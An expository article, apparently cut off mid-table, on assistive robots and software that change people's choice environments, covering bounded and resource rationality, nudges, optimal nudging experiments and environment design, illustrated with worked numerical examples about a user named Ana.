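# Assistive robots that change the environments in which people decide

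## The proposal and the ideas behind it

An assistive robot is a machine that acts to help a person reach their own goals. It can take over a task, such as fetching a glass or cutting up food. It can also help less directly by changing the surroundings in which the person makes decisions, such as what lies within reach, what a screen shows or what happens if the person does nothing. Software can do much the same, so the broader term "assistant" covers both robots and programs. The choice environment is everything outside a person's head that shapes a decision, including the options, their order, the information on display, the effort each option takes and the layout of the room.

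In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, a survey of cognitive science for robot engineers that a journal published in 2022, Ho and Griffiths (2021) suggest that robots could help people get more out of their limited time and attention by changing the environments in which they decide. The two Princeton researchers give the idea one sentence, writing that if people are rational but short of mental resources, it becomes possible to ask how a robot could "modify the environments in which humans are making decisions" for this purpose. They do not say which changes a robot should make, how it would choose among them or what would count as success, and none of the three research directions at the end of their review includes the idea. They do give a reason for thinking it could work, which rests on an argument about human rationality that began in the 1950s.

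### Bounded rationality

Economists had long modelled people as knowing the available options, ranking every outcome and computing the best choice. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon set out to replace this model with one in which people have only the information and computing power of real organisms. He estimated that a chess player looking sixteen moves ahead from the middle of a game would face about 10²⁴ legal continuations, while a player who looks only for clearly winning positions might examine fewer than 100. Similarly, someone selling a house may have to answer each offer before seeing the next, so the seller settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon later named this strategy satisficing, and used the term bounded rationality for deciding with limited time, information and computing power.

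Simon's 1955 paper dealt with the mind and promised a sequel on the environment, which came out in 1956. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory, and recalls Simon's later example of an ant that uses its surroundings to find its way more easily. The same rule of thumb can therefore work well in one place and badly in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* notes that where many insects are on plants and few are in the air, a bird that picks them off leaves will eat better than one that catches them in flight. *Chapter 105 Rationality the Fast and Frugal Way* compares the mind and the environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, since nobody can explain how scissors cut by studying only one blade.

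A decision may go badly because the person's method does not suit the setting, and someone who wants to help can then change either one. Simon noted that some of what a decision-maker has to take as given lies within the person, such as memory and speed of computation. A robot cannot do much about those, but it can move the furniture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the spatial arrangement of things can simplify perception, choice and mental computation.

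### Resource rationality

Simon thought that people's shortcuts might not be the best ones even for a mind of limited power. Resource rationality makes a stronger bet: people make near-best use of the mental resources they have, trading the quality of a decision against the cost of thinking. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, express the trade as a subtraction. In simplified form:

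value of a way of thinking = E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)]

E means the expected, or average, amount. The first term is how good the resulting decision is for the person. The second is the value lost by thinking, which depends on the time it takes (t), the mental resources it ties up (ρ) and what those resources would have been worth elsewhere (λ). A resource-rational person uses whichever method scores highest among those a human brain can run. People don't have to work out the best method on the spot, because on this account evolution and learning have already done most of that.

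Suppose a household robot sets out food and can show information about it on a small screen. Ana, who lives with it, wants to eat less salt, and there are six packets on the counter. To use invented numbers, grabbing the nearest packet takes no effort and gets her a snack worth 5 points on average. Reading two labels gets her one worth 6.5, but we subtract a point per label for time and bother, which leaves 4.5. Reading all six gets her one worth 8 and leaves 2. So she grabs the nearest, and an observer who looks only at how much salt she eats may conclude that she is careless. Now the robot shows the salt content of every packet on its screen in large type, and we subtract only 0.2 points for each packet she checks. Reading all six now leaves 6.8, the best result available, so Ana starts to compare packets, even though the robot has neither trained her nor chosen for her.

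Lieder and Griffiths explain several well-known biases in the same way. One is anchoring. When people estimate an unknown number, they tend to start from an initial figure and adjust it, but they stop short of the correct value, so the estimate leans towards the starting point. On Lieder and Griffiths' account, stopping there is sensible, because each further adjustment takes time and at some point the extra accuracy is no longer worth it. Psychologists have usually taken anchoring as a sign that people think too little.

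How closely people meet this standard is an open question. In one line of work on planning that Lieder and Griffiths report, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, and agreed with the optimal strategy about 55% of the time. That is a good score, but it measures how well people decide in the environment as it stands. Ana would benefit from the large type even if she scored 100%, because it reduces the effort of reading, which she was already managing as well as anyone could.

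The theory also has a weakness that matters for robots. Researchers often infer how much effort thinking takes from the behaviour they want to explain, and Lieder and Griffiths warn that careless assumptions about this effort can make irrational behaviour look reasonable. They add that people need enough relevant experience to adapt, which makes their behaviour hard to predict in a new environment, such as a kitchen that a robot has just rearranged.

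### Decisions in steps

An assistant needs a model of sequential choices to predict what a rearrangement will do. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (the situations a person can be in), actions, transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead to each next state) and rewards, which can be negative.

Ana's supper makes a small MDP. She is at the table, and there are crackers in front of her worth 4 points. In the pantry there may be soup, worth 8. Walking there and back costs 3 points, and the chance that the soup is still there is 0.8; if it has gone, she comes back to the crackers. The walk is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 − 3 = 4.2, slightly more than staying put. The robot can improve on this in several ways:

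- by moving the soup closer, so that fetching it costs 1 point instead of 3, it changes the rewards, and the walk is worth 6.2;
- by restocking the soup so that it never runs out, it changes the transition probabilities, and the walk is worth 5;
- by showing on its screen whether there is soup, it changes what Ana can observe. She walks only when the trip will pay, and on average she gets 4.8.

Researchers call this kind of intervention environment design. The designer chooses changes to an MDP's rewards, transitions or observations so that whoever acts in it does better by some stated measure.

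Thinking can be modeled the same way, with beliefs as the states and steps of thought as the actions, which makes a metalevel MDP. Ho and Griffiths describe an application in which people choose among three snacks while an eye tracker records their gaze. The model treats each moment of looking at a snack as a noisy sample of how much the person would like it, and another look is worthwhile only if it is expected to improve the choice enough. In the recordings, people look longer at the snacks they value more. The model accounts for this pattern, since those are the snacks that matter for the final choice. If a model can predict where people look, an assistant could in principle use it to decide where to place things.

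### Nudges, and two pictures of the person being helped

The idea of improving decisions by changing the environment in which people make them predates the robot proposal. In 2008 the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein published *Nudge*, which made the practice popular with governments. They call the structure of a decision's context choice architecture. A nudge is a change to it that predictably alters behaviour without removing options or changing incentives much. Congiu and Moscati (2022), in *A review of nudges*, identify two further conditions in the original definition. A nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid, and it must affect real people even though a perfectly rational agent would ignore it. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts healthy food where customers will see and reach it first. Another common tool is the default, which is the option a person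 gets by doing nothing. For example, a firm may enrol its workers in a pension plan unless they opt out.

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudging partly by arguing that nobody can avoid it. *Nudges and bounded rationality* (Barbini, 2025) recounts their argument that the dishes in a cafeteria have to be in some order, and that any order will influence what people take. The same is true when a robot lays a table.

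Barbini argues that nudge theory is fundamentally incompatible with Simon's theory, although it draws on his vocabulary. Thaler and Sunstein build on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's research on people's systematic errors, and the choice architect they describe makes use of those errors. If people are merely irrational, a helper can do little except correct their mistakes or exploit them, and either way it needs to know what the right choice would have been. When people are rational but limited, however, a helper can reduce the effort of thinking and leave the choosing to them.

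Evidence on one textbook bias favours the view that people are limited rather than irrational. Experimenters offered people an online subscription to a journal for $59, a print subscription for $125, or both together for $125. Nobody has a reason to take print alone, yet including it led more people to buy the expensive bundle. According to research that Congiu and Moscati cite, such "decoy" effects disappear when people have enough time and a good enough incentive to revise their choice. This is what we would expect if people made the error because they were saving effort, though the finding covers only one bias.

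The assumption also matters for prediction. Ho and Griffiths want a theory that engineers can apply in settings nobody has yet observed. A list of biases does not provide one, because it is hard to tell which bias will dominate in a new situation. Neural networks trained on data from about 10,000 pairs of gambles predicted people's choices better than any existing psychological theory, but such systems can fail outside the domain they were trained on. A robot considering a new kitchen arrangement has no data on it, so it has to derive what Ana will do from what she wants and how much effort thinking takes her.

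The contrast between the two pictures is less sharp in practice. Suppose that the robot, instead of improving the screen, puts the packet it judges best for Ana nearest to her hand. If it judges correctly, she gets the snack worth 8 without spending effort on the choice, which beats the 6.8 she gets from clear labels. If it has counted the salt but does not know that she dislikes rye, she gets one worth 3. Assuming she takes whatever is nearest, the robot has to be right more than 76% of the time before placement does better than information. Taking the nearest packet can be rational for a person with limited resources, but it still leaves her open to exploitation by whoever decides which packet that is.

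### What an assistant can change

Ana's robot has six things to work with.

| What changes | What the household robot does |
|---|---|
| Cost of information | Turns the packets so that the salt content faces Ana and she need not pick each one up |
| Default | Serves low-salt soup on weekdays unless she asks for something else |
| Display | Shows salt as a share of her daily limit instead of in milligrams, with the lowest first |
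| Menu | Sets out four dishes and leaves the other eight in the cupboard |
| Rewards | Washes up whenever she cooks, so that a home-made meal costs her less effort |
| Physical layout | Keeps fruit on the counter and crisps on a high shelf |

One act often changes several of these. Putting a bowl of soup on the table changes the layout, saves the person a walk, and may work as a default. Not all of the changes are nudges. Locking the cupboard would remove options, and a large enough reward is an ordinary incentive. Even the large type on the screen fits the definition awkwardly. A perfectly rational agent that could read and compare instantly and without effort would ignore the size of the letters, but a person with ten minutes to eat would be foolish to ignore it.

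### The main views

Some researchers propose that the assistant use optimal nudging, in which a computer searches for the choice environment where a person does best, given a model of how that person thinks and how much effort the thinking takes. The approach is appealing because it replaces a designer's hunches with a stated objective, the quantity the assistant tries to maximize.

Others would rather improve people's own skill at deciding, through what they call boosts. Ana might learn to check one number on each packet, which she could still do in a shop without a robot. The two camps overlap. Lieder and Griffiths recommend teaching people simple rules that suit their limited resources, but they also suggest decision aids and presenting problems in a form that fits the strategies people already use.

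A third position is based on autonomy, which means making one's own choices for one's own reasons, although philosophers disagree about what that requires. On this view, a robot that arranges the kitchen so that Ana eats less salt makes part of her decision for her, and this may wrong her even if she would have chosen the same meal anyway.

Much of the disagreement is about how well the assistant can infer what Ana wants. Its main evidence is her choices, which are shaped by the same limits it is trying to relieve. If she picks salty crackers all week, she may like them, or she may dislike reading small print. People also disagree about whether hiding eight dishes to save her attention is a service or a form of control, and whether it matters that she can still open the cupboard. They also question whether gains in a laboratory carry over to homes and shops, where the company that built the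 robot may want to sell its own food.

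## Calculating which choice environment helps most

A robot that can move packets, change defaults and redesign a screen can create far more arrangements than it could ever try out on Ana. In *Optimal nudging*, Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020) proposed calculating the best one. Their method applies to any choice environment, and they tested it on a computer screen. Griffiths also co-wrote the review that contains the robot proposal.

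Successful nudges can have large effects. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), for example, cites a study of US retirement plans in which automatic enrolment raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%. But designers have worked largely by trial and error. Callaway and colleagues point out that there is little rigorous theory of how a choice environment interacts with the way people decide, so each new domain can require another expensive search. A household robot would face this problem every day, and it cannot run a trial with thousands of participants to decide where to store food.

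### A model of thinking

The method models thinking as a metalevel MDP, in which a person moves from one belief to another by taking steps of thought. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021), which uses the same model to study planning, defines it by four parts, M = (B, C, T, r):

- B is the set of beliefs the person can hold;
- C is the set of computations, or steps of thinking, including a special one, ⊥, that ends the thinking and leads to a choice;
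- T gives the probability that a computation will turn one belief into another;
- r gives the rewards, which are negative for every step of thinking and, for ⊥, equal the value of what the person then chooses.

Suppose Ana is choosing between two soups for supper. Option A is her usual one, worth 50 points to her. Option B is new, and is equally likely to be worth 20 or 90 points, depending on an ingredient listed in the small print. Reading the label takes time and strains her eyes, which subtracts 20 points.

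She starts out believing that B is equally likely to be worth 20 or 90 points. If she chooses without reading the label, she takes B, which is worth 55 on average. If she reads the label, half the time she learns that B is worth 20 and takes A, which is worth 50, and half the time she learns that B is worth 90 and takes it. These outcomes average 70, so the information is worth 70 − 55 = 15 points to her. Reading the label takes away 20 points, so she is right to choose B without reading it, even though she will dislike the soup half the time.

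Ana chooses according to what she believes, but Callaway and colleagues score her choice by its actual value. An assistant that knows more than she does can therefore predict that she will make a mistake, even when her decision is reasonable given what she knows.

Economists have a similar theory called rational inattention, in which people ignore some information because getting it would take more effort than it is worth. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* notes that a nudge can then count as a change in the effort needed to get information.

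### The four steps

The designer first writes the decision as a metalevel MDP, as in the soup example. The second step is to list the changes the assistant may make. These could in principle include new ways of thinking, which would bring the method close to boosts, but Callaway and colleagues confined themselves to making existing steps of thinking cheaper. If λ(c) is the reduction for step c, the limits are:

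0 ≤ λ(c) ≤ cost of c, and the sum of all λ(c) ≤ Z

The assistant therefore cannot make any information harder to find, and it cannot reduce the effort of finding it below zero. Its total reduction in effort must also stay within a budget, Z. Without a budget, the trivial answer would be to make all information effortless to find. In practice, resources such as screen space or room at the front of a shelf are always limited.

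Third, the designer states the objective, f(M̃; θ). Here M̃ is the modified decision problem and θ is the true state of the world, which in this example means what soup B is really worth to Ana. The last step is to find the modification with the highest score:

M̃* = argmax f(M̃; θ)

To score a modification, the computer has to predict what the person will do once it is in place. Working out the best possible way of thinking takes a lot of computing, so the researchers assume a simpler one, the meta-greedy policy. At each point, the person compares deciding now with taking one more step of thinking and then deciding. A person who thinks this way can miss useful information. If two labels would change Ana's mind together but neither would alone, a meta-greedy Ana reads neither. But the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of possible steps, and earlier research found that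 the policy explains people's behaviour in a similar task nearly as well as the optimal one does.

The search is approximate as well. The program starts by putting the whole budget into one step of thinking, then tries sharing it with a second, and so on. The researchers found that this method slightly outperformed a more sophisticated one. "Optimal" therefore means the best change that a quick search could find among those the designer allowed.

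### What to maximize

Callaway and colleagues give formulas for three objectives. In simplified notation, b is the belief a person holds when she stops thinking, π(a | b) is the probability that she then chooses option a, and EU(a; θ) is what that option is really worth to her on average.

f(action) = E[π(a* | b)]

A computer can choose the environment that maximizes the probability that a person picks a particular option, a*. This objective suits campaigns to get more people to recycle or register as organ donors. The computer will usually make it easy to learn information that favors a* or counts against the other options.

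f(utility) = E[Σ π(a | b) × EU(a; θ)]

This measures how good her choice is for her, whichever option she takes. It would suit an assistant meant to help people eat better or hold more balanced investments.

f(meta) = E[Σ r(b, c)]

This objective adds up all the rewards in the metalevel MDP, so it equals the quality of the choice minus a penalty for the thinking that led to it. The researchers used it in their 2020 experiment.

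The soup example shows how they differ.

| What the robot does | How often Ana takes B | Average value of her soup | Average after the cost of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the cost of reading at 20 | 100% | 55 | 55 |
| Always cuts it to 14 | 50% | 70 | 56 |
| Always cuts it to 5 | 50% | 70 | 65 |
| Cuts it to 5 only when B is bad | 50% | 70 | 67.5 |

If the company that makes B also makes the robot, it may prefer the first objective with B as the target. The robot would then leave the small print alone, because Ana already takes B every time. Under the second objective, reducing the effort of reading the label to 14 points is as good as reducing it to 5, because either way Ana reads it and gets a soup worth 70 on average. But at 14 points, the effort cancels nearly all of her gain, leaving her only 1 point better off than if the robot had done nothing. Only the third objective takes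 this effort into account.

The last row shows what the third objective recommends if the robot knows which kind of soup B is and can cut the label's cost to 5. When B is bad, cutting the cost raises Ana's result from 20 to 50 − 5 = 45. When B is good, she would take it anyway, and cutting the cost would only lead her to lose 5 points confirming that it is good, so the robot leaves the cost at 20 and she gets the full 90. The average of 45 and 90 is 67.5.

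Some experimental evidence supports counting effort. In *The Double Dividend of Nudges*, Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch (2024) gave laboratory participants two tasks at once and made one easier, either by simplifying it or by providing a good default. Participants chose better in that task and also did substantially better in the other, because they had more attention to spare. An assistant that judged its work only by the quality of the supper would miss this second benefit.

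The strongest argument for calculating nudges is that the designer has to state what they are for. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit first may never have decided whether the aim is to sell fruit, improve customers' health or shorten the queue. When the aim is written as a formula, critics can examine it, and Callaway and colleagues point out that the people being nudged could choose it themselves. They could even ask for nudges that make decisions easier without systematically changing them, which conventional nudges rarely aim to do.

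Another argument is that making information easier to get is a mild form of influence, because every option stays available at the same price. If the robot makes a label easier to read regardless of its content, and Ana decides well, she will do at least as well on average, because she can always choose as she did before. A default doesn't guarantee this, since a person who accepts it can end up with something worse than she would have chosen alone.

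### The 2020 experiment

To test the method, Callaway and colleagues adapted Mouselab, a long-established laboratory game in which players click to get information. Each player chose among six options, each with three possible payoffs. After the choice, the computer drew one of 100 balls in three colours, and the ball's colour determined which payoff the player received. Players could see how many balls there were of each colour, but most of the payoffs were hidden. Uncovering one took between one and four clicks, and players lost a point for each click. Clicking stands in for thinking, and because the researchers set the penalty, they know exactly how many points each step takes away.

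Payoffs averaged about 75 points, and uncovering all of them would have cost 36 points on average. The computer could take 6 points off these costs. In half of the games it placed the reductions where the method recommended, and in the other half it made three randomly chosen payoffs 2 points cheaper each to uncover. The 150 online participants all lived in the United States and played both kinds of game.

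| Average per game, in points | Random reductions | Optimal reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the chosen option | 85.54 | 93.14 |
| Spent on clicks | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Net earnings | 81.55 | 89.66 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Of the 8.11 points people gained, 7.6 came from better choices and only about half a point came from saved clicks, because players never clicked much to begin with. The main benefit was that the few clicks they made uncovered more useful facts.

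However, almost any sensible designer should be able to beat random placement, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether calculation does better than good judgement. The experiment also had no games without reductions, so we cannot tell how much the random reductions helped.

### Four more experiments

*Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2023), a longer paper by the same researchers, describes a nudge as any change to the problem of how to make a decision. Its framework therefore covers defaults, suggestions and highlighting as well as calculated nudges. The paper reports that its models account for the known effects of the first three, and that calculated nudges improve decisions more than intuitive rules of thumb do. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) gives the same tasks to AI agents and restates the human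 results. An earlier version of that study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), describes the rules of thumb in more detail.

In all four experiments, players chose among baskets of prizes. The screen showed how many points each kind of prize was worth, but players had to pay to see how many of each kind a basket contained. A basket's value was the total points of its prizes. Someone who picked a basket blindly would earn 150 points on average, while the best possible strategy under the resource-rational model would earn about 184.

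**Defaults.** In half of the 32 games, the computer offered players a default basket, which they could accept or decline at the start. It was always the basket with the most prizes in total, regardless of what each prize was worth. Players ended up with this basket in 51% of the games without an offer and 88% of the games with one. They earned an average of 161 points without an offer and 175 with one.

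Accepting the default was often sensible. When all the prizes are worth about the same, the basket with the most prizes is probably the best, and taking it saves players from having to look inside. The number of prizes is a worse guide when one prize is worth far more than the rest. According to Cherep and colleagues, players accepted the default about as often when it was the best basket as when it was not. They had not yet seen what was inside, so they had little way to tell the difference.

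The computer suggested one basket and uncovered its largest count for free, either at the start of the game or after the player had made a provisional choice. Although the computer did not try to suggest a good basket, players took the suggested one 35% of the time when the suggestion came early and 25% when it came late, compared with about 17% for a random pick among the six baskets. The 2025 version, which uses a different statistical model, gives 37% and 34%, so the effect of timing is uncertain.

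Earnings barely changed, at 171 points without suggestions, 171 with early ones and 174 with late ones. The suggestions influenced which basket people took without making them noticeably better off. An assistant that counted how often Ana followed its advice would have recorded a success, and only the second and third objectives would reflect how little people gained.

The computer highlighted one kind of prize, picked at random, by charging players 1 point instead of 3 to see how many of it a basket held. Players looked at the highlighted prize first 94% of the time when it was the most valuable one, and 57% of the time when it was not. Average earnings rose from 168 to 175 points, or from 169 to 179 in the 2025 version, partly because of the lower charge.

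Players were much more discriminating here than with defaults, probably because the screen showed what each prize was worth. They could see at a glance whether the highlighted one was important. If this is right, a nudge is safer when the person can quickly check whether it is a good one. Ana can easily see that the robot has put a large label on a packet of food she never eats, but it's much harder for her to tell whether its default soup was a sensible choice.

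The fourth experiment most directly tests whether it helps to calculate which information to reveal. There were five baskets and five kinds of prize, giving 25 hidden counts, and the computer uncovered six of them before the player started. It always chose three at random. Depending on the game, the other three were also random, were the most extreme counts (those furthest from 5, which a designer might choose by intuition), or were the counts that the resource-rational model recommended.

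Players earned 163 points with random reveals, 170 with extreme ones and 175 with ones calculated to be optimal. They could have earned 150 points by picking blindly, so the optimal reveals gained them 25 points, almost double the 13 they gained from random reveals. The amount of free information was the same each time, so the difference must come from which facts the computer showed. This is better evidence than the 2020 experiment provides, because the optimal reveals beat a reasonable alternative, the extreme reveals, as well as random ones.

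Both results provide little evidence about how people decide when the stakes are high. Thirty points were worth one US cent, so the difference between random and optimal reveals was less than half a cent per game. People choosing a pension or a medical treatment have stronger reasons to think, and may behave differently.

### How much depends on the laboratory

These games give the designer several things that a robot in a kitchen would lack, most obviously a view of people's thinking. Nobody can watch Ana wonder whether to read a label, so the robot would have to infer from her behavior how much effort reading takes her, and it could easily be wrong. Suppose it believes it has cut that effort to 5, but she has mislaid her glasses and the true figure is 17. Reading the label is still worth only 15 to her, so she takes B without reading it and averages 55, the same as if the robot had done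 nothing.

Callaway and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but reply that "even a heavily simplified decision-making model may be adequate" to produce helpful nudges, if not the best possible ones. The fourth experiment supports them. Showing the most extreme counts, which requires no model of thinking, achieved about 60% of the full calculation's improvement over random reveals. But this also weakens the case for the full calculation, because a robot with a poor model of Ana may do better to use the simple rule.

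A larger difficulty is that the designer of these games knows the true payoffs. The objective f(M̃; θ) includes the true state of the world, so the computer can use the payoffs to decide where to place its reductions. Even the rule of showing extreme counts requires looking at the hidden numbers. An assistant that knows this much could simply tell the person what to choose. If the robot knows that B is bad, it can say so, and if Ana trusts it, she averages 70 points without reading anything. Neither the 2020 experiment nor the fourth 2023 experiment compared optimal nudges with a plain recommendation.

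The defenders' best answer is that assistants usually know only part of what matters. The robot may have the list of ingredients but not know which of them Ana dislikes. If it makes the label easier to read, she can combine its knowledge with her own. The four steps allow for this, because the computer can average a change's score over all the states the robot considers possible instead of scoring it against the one true state. For the soups, the best change is then to cut the cost to 5 whatever B is like, which gives Ana 65 points, 10 more than she would get without help. The robot doesn't need to know anything about this particular soup to do this.

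Acting on unreliable guesses can make things worse. Suppose the robot guesses whether B is good or bad and makes the label easy to read only when it guesses bad. If it is right with probability p, Ana averages 52.5 + 15p points. This beats always making the label easy to read only if p is above about 0.83. A robot that guesses correctly four times out of five should therefore ignore its guesses and make every label easy to read. How well a robot can learn Ana's tastes is a separate problem.

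The method also assumes that people think in a near-optimal way. Ana need not calculate anything, but her habits have to produce roughly the right behaviour. This is a demanding assumption, since people in the planning research described earlier agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. Callaway and colleagues (2020) reply that the assumption is not essential, because a designer could use a different model of the person.

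That is true mathematically, but the designer then has to find the other model. Resource rationality was appealing partly because it predicts what people will do in settings nobody has yet observed. If the designer has to measure Ana's habits in each new situation, the method loses much of its advantage over trial and error. The assumption is probably safest for decisions she makes often, in a kitchen that changes little.

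### What people infer from a nudge

The 2020 model also leaves out the possibility that people wonder why someone is nudging them. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a person who can infer the nudger's goal may choose differently.

People have good reason to make such inferences. An employee whose firm enrols her in a pension plan may stay in it because leaving takes effort, or because she takes the default as advice. Either explanation fits the rise from 49% to 86%. If she stays because of the effort, her opinion of the firm matters little, but if she stays because she trusts its judgement, the same default could fail at a firm whose workers suspect it of saving money at their expense.

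Some nudges are hard to explain by the effort of thinking. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* cites research in which patients were far more likely to accept a treatment when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its mortality rate. Subtracting either rate from 100% gives the other, so the difference in effort is tiny. But a doctor who chooses to talk about survival may be hinting that the treatment is good. *Rational Choice in Context* (Sher, McKenzie and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that seemingly incidental features of a choice often carry such relevant information, and that people are sensitive to it. On this view, some apparent biases are reasonable responses to that information.

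In the soup example, the nudge works better if Ana draws inferences from it. The robot makes the label easy to read only when B is bad. If Ana understands this policy, she treats large type as a warning and takes A without reading the label. When the type is small, she takes B with confidence. She averages (50 + 90) / 2 = 70 points, compared with 67.5 if she does not know what the robot is doing. The difference comes from the effort of reading labels whose message she could have guessed.

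She should skip the reading only if the robot is reliable. If it judges B correctly 80% of the time, the large type still leaves a one in five chance that B is the better soup. Taking A without reading gives her 50 points, while reading first gives her an average of 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 − 5 = 53.

Mistaken inferences can lower Ana's score. Suppose the robot makes every label easy to read, but Ana thinks it does so only as a warning. She then takes A every time and gets 50 points, less than the 55 she averaged without help. She can also lose points by failing to draw an inference when she should. Suppose the manufacturer prints large labels only on its good soups. If Ana doesn't know this, she loses 5 points reading each large label and takes the bad soups unread, averaging 52.5. If she knew, she would treat small print as a warning and average 70.

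The 2020 experiment could not detect any of this. Callaway and colleagues randomly varied the number of clicks needed to uncover each payoff in every game to disguise the computer's reductions. A player who needed only a few clicks to uncover a payoff could not tell whether the computer had reduced the number. The results therefore apply to people who cannot see the nudge. Ana lives with her robot and sees it turn the packets round, and over a few weeks she will form a theory, correct or not, about why it does this.

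The simplest remedy is for the robot to explain its policy. In this example, doing so improves the result because the robot has the same objective as Ana, whereas many discussions of nudging treat openness as a concession to ethics that may weaken the effect. Openness would not help a robot whose real objective was to sell soup B, because a customer who understood that policy would have good reason to read the small print more carefully or buy a different robot.

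## Robots that rearrange tasks and physical surroundings

In the experiments on calculated nudges, people made one choice at a time on a screen. Cooking a meal takes dozens of choices, and people already arrange their ingredients and tools to make thinking easier. In *The Intelligent Use of Space*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1995) classified such arrangements by whether they simplify choice, perception or mental computation. He drew mainly on videos of people cooking, packing and assembling things, and on observations in supermarkets and workshops.

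Dividing a kitchen into stations simplifies choice. Vegetables beside the sink need washing and those beside the chopping board need cutting, so the cook can see what to do next without remembering a plan. Another cook, who had to spread slices of tomato, mushroom and pepper evenly around an unfamiliar oval platter, made perception easier by laying out each ingredient in its own row. People judge length more accurately than area or volume, so she could tell from the shrinking rows what was running low without counting. A man on a diet who needed three-quarters of two-thirds of a cup of cottage cheese avoided multiplying fractions. He measured out two-thirds of a cup, shaped it into a circle, marked it into quarters and put one quarter aside.

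Some rearrangements only supply information, while others do physical work. Kirsh tells them apart by imagining an oracle that instantly answers any question. A rearrangement is purely informational if the oracle's answer would have been just as useful. Turning a packet round so that Ana can read the salt content is informational, because the oracle could have told her the figure. Chopping her carrots is physical work, because she would still need them chopped whatever the oracle told her. The robot proposal is mostly about informational help, but much of the research on assistive robots concerns physical work.

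Kirsh's examples also show a risk in building robots that tidy. Short-order cooks leave a knife or fork beside the ingredient they will use next, as if to mark their place in the plan. A robot that puts the fork in the dishwasher removes that marker. Kirsh adds that an arrangement that holds information for an expert may mean nothing to a novice. The same may be true for a robot that is new to a kitchen.

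He also doubted that anyone could meaningfully estimate how much mental computation a good arrangement saves, because people use different methods and shortcuts. If he is right, it would be hard to calculate the best kitchen layout from a theory of thinking alone. But a designer doesn't need this estimate if they can predict what people will do in each arrangement and how well things will turn out.

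### Environment design as a two-level problem

Zhang, Chen and Parkes (2009), in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, put this prediction problem into a general form. In the outer problem, a designer chooses a change to the environment. In the inner problem, a person decides what to do once the change is in place. The designer cannot solve the outer problem without predicting the answer to the inner one. In simplified notation:

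choose Δ to maximize G(x, Δ), where x = f(θ, e + Δ)

Here e is the current environment and Δ is the change, which must come from a list of permitted changes. θ is the person's preferences and abilities, f is how they turn these into a decision, x is that decision, and G is how much the designer values the result. In one of the researchers' examples, the owner of a website adds or moves parts of a page to get users to contribute more. They also imagined people influencing robots this way, by placing obstacles or changing the lighting, whereas in the proposal for assistive robots the robot is the designer.

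An assistive robot's goal should depend on what the person values. Zhang and colleagues allow for this, noting that the designer may be altruistic, but they analyze goals that depend only on what the person does and what the designer changes. Their results therefore apply most directly to a designer who wants people to take a particular action, such as a website owner who wants more uploads.

They also consider a designer who does not know θ. The designer makes a change, watches what the person does, rules out every θ that does not fit, and tries again. If there are N possible sets of preferences, this takes at most N rounds, plus a few more to find the best achievable result. The proof assumes that the person does not think about how their behaviour will affect later changes to the environment. Ana might well think about this. If she learns that the robot buys a better soup whenever she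 leaves the cheap one, she may leave it on purpose, and the robot will draw the wrong conclusion about her tastes.

### People who look only a few steps ahead

The designer needs a realistic f, and for a task of many steps the obvious choice, a person who plans perfectly, is a poor one. Yu and Ho (2022), in *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, replaced the perfect planner with people who give too little weight to the future. (This is Chien-Ju Ho, not the Mark Ho who co-wrote the robot proposal.) Their models differ in d(t), the weight a person gives to a reward t steps away:

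- a consistent planner uses d(t) = γᵗ, where γ is a number up to 1, so the weight falls at a steady rate;
- a short-sighted person does the same up to a horizon of τ steps and ignores everything beyond it;
- a person with present bias uses d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then levels off.

Present bias makes people change their minds as time passes. If k = 1 and each step is a day, $10 today counts as 10 and $11 tomorrow counts as 11/2 = 5.5, so the person takes the $10. If both payments are 100 days further off, they count as 10/101 ≈ 0.099 and 11/102 ≈ 0.108, so the same person would rather wait for the $11.

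The designer's problem is then:

maximize Σₜ Σₛ pₜ(s) × R(s, π(s, t)), subject to Σ |c(s, a)| ≤ B

The designer changes the reward for taking action a in state s by an amount c(s, a), and the changes together must stay within a budget B. The person then chooses the behaviour π that looks best given the new rewards and their own d(t). This behaviour determines pₜ(s), the chance that the person is in state s at time t. R is what the designer gains from each action.

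Yu and Ho also let the designer offer a reward at the moment of decision. They call this an action nudge, although in Thaler and Sunstein's terms it is an ordinary incentive. The reward has to cover the difference in how good the person's preferred action and the designer's look to that person. If crackers look worth 4 points to Ana and cooking looks worth 2.5, the robot has to offer 1.5 points.

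Yu and Ho prove that a designer who assumes a person plans consistently, when the person is actually short-sighted, may achieve almost none of what the right model would have achieved. For example, a prize of 100 points three steps away has no effect on someone who looks only one step ahead, but a single point on the first step might have started them in the right direction.

Yu and Ho show that finding the best changes is NP-hard in general, even with the right model, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. For changes made in advance, they assume that people usually, but not always, take the action that looks best. Small changes in reward then cause small changes in behaviour, so their program can improve a design bit by bit.

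To test whether the designs work on people, the researchers recruited 300 online workers to play six games each. Players moved up, down, left or right on a grid of 100 squares, collecting the points on each square, which determined their bonus. They could see the points only on squares one, two or three steps away, depending on the game. One group played the games unchanged, another saw squares whose points the program had altered, and a third saw occasional messages offering a bonus for moving in a certain direction.

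| | Unchanged | Altered points | Offers on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the unchanged games | – | 142.9 | 119.2 |
| Average cost of the changes | – | 73.7 | 50.3 |
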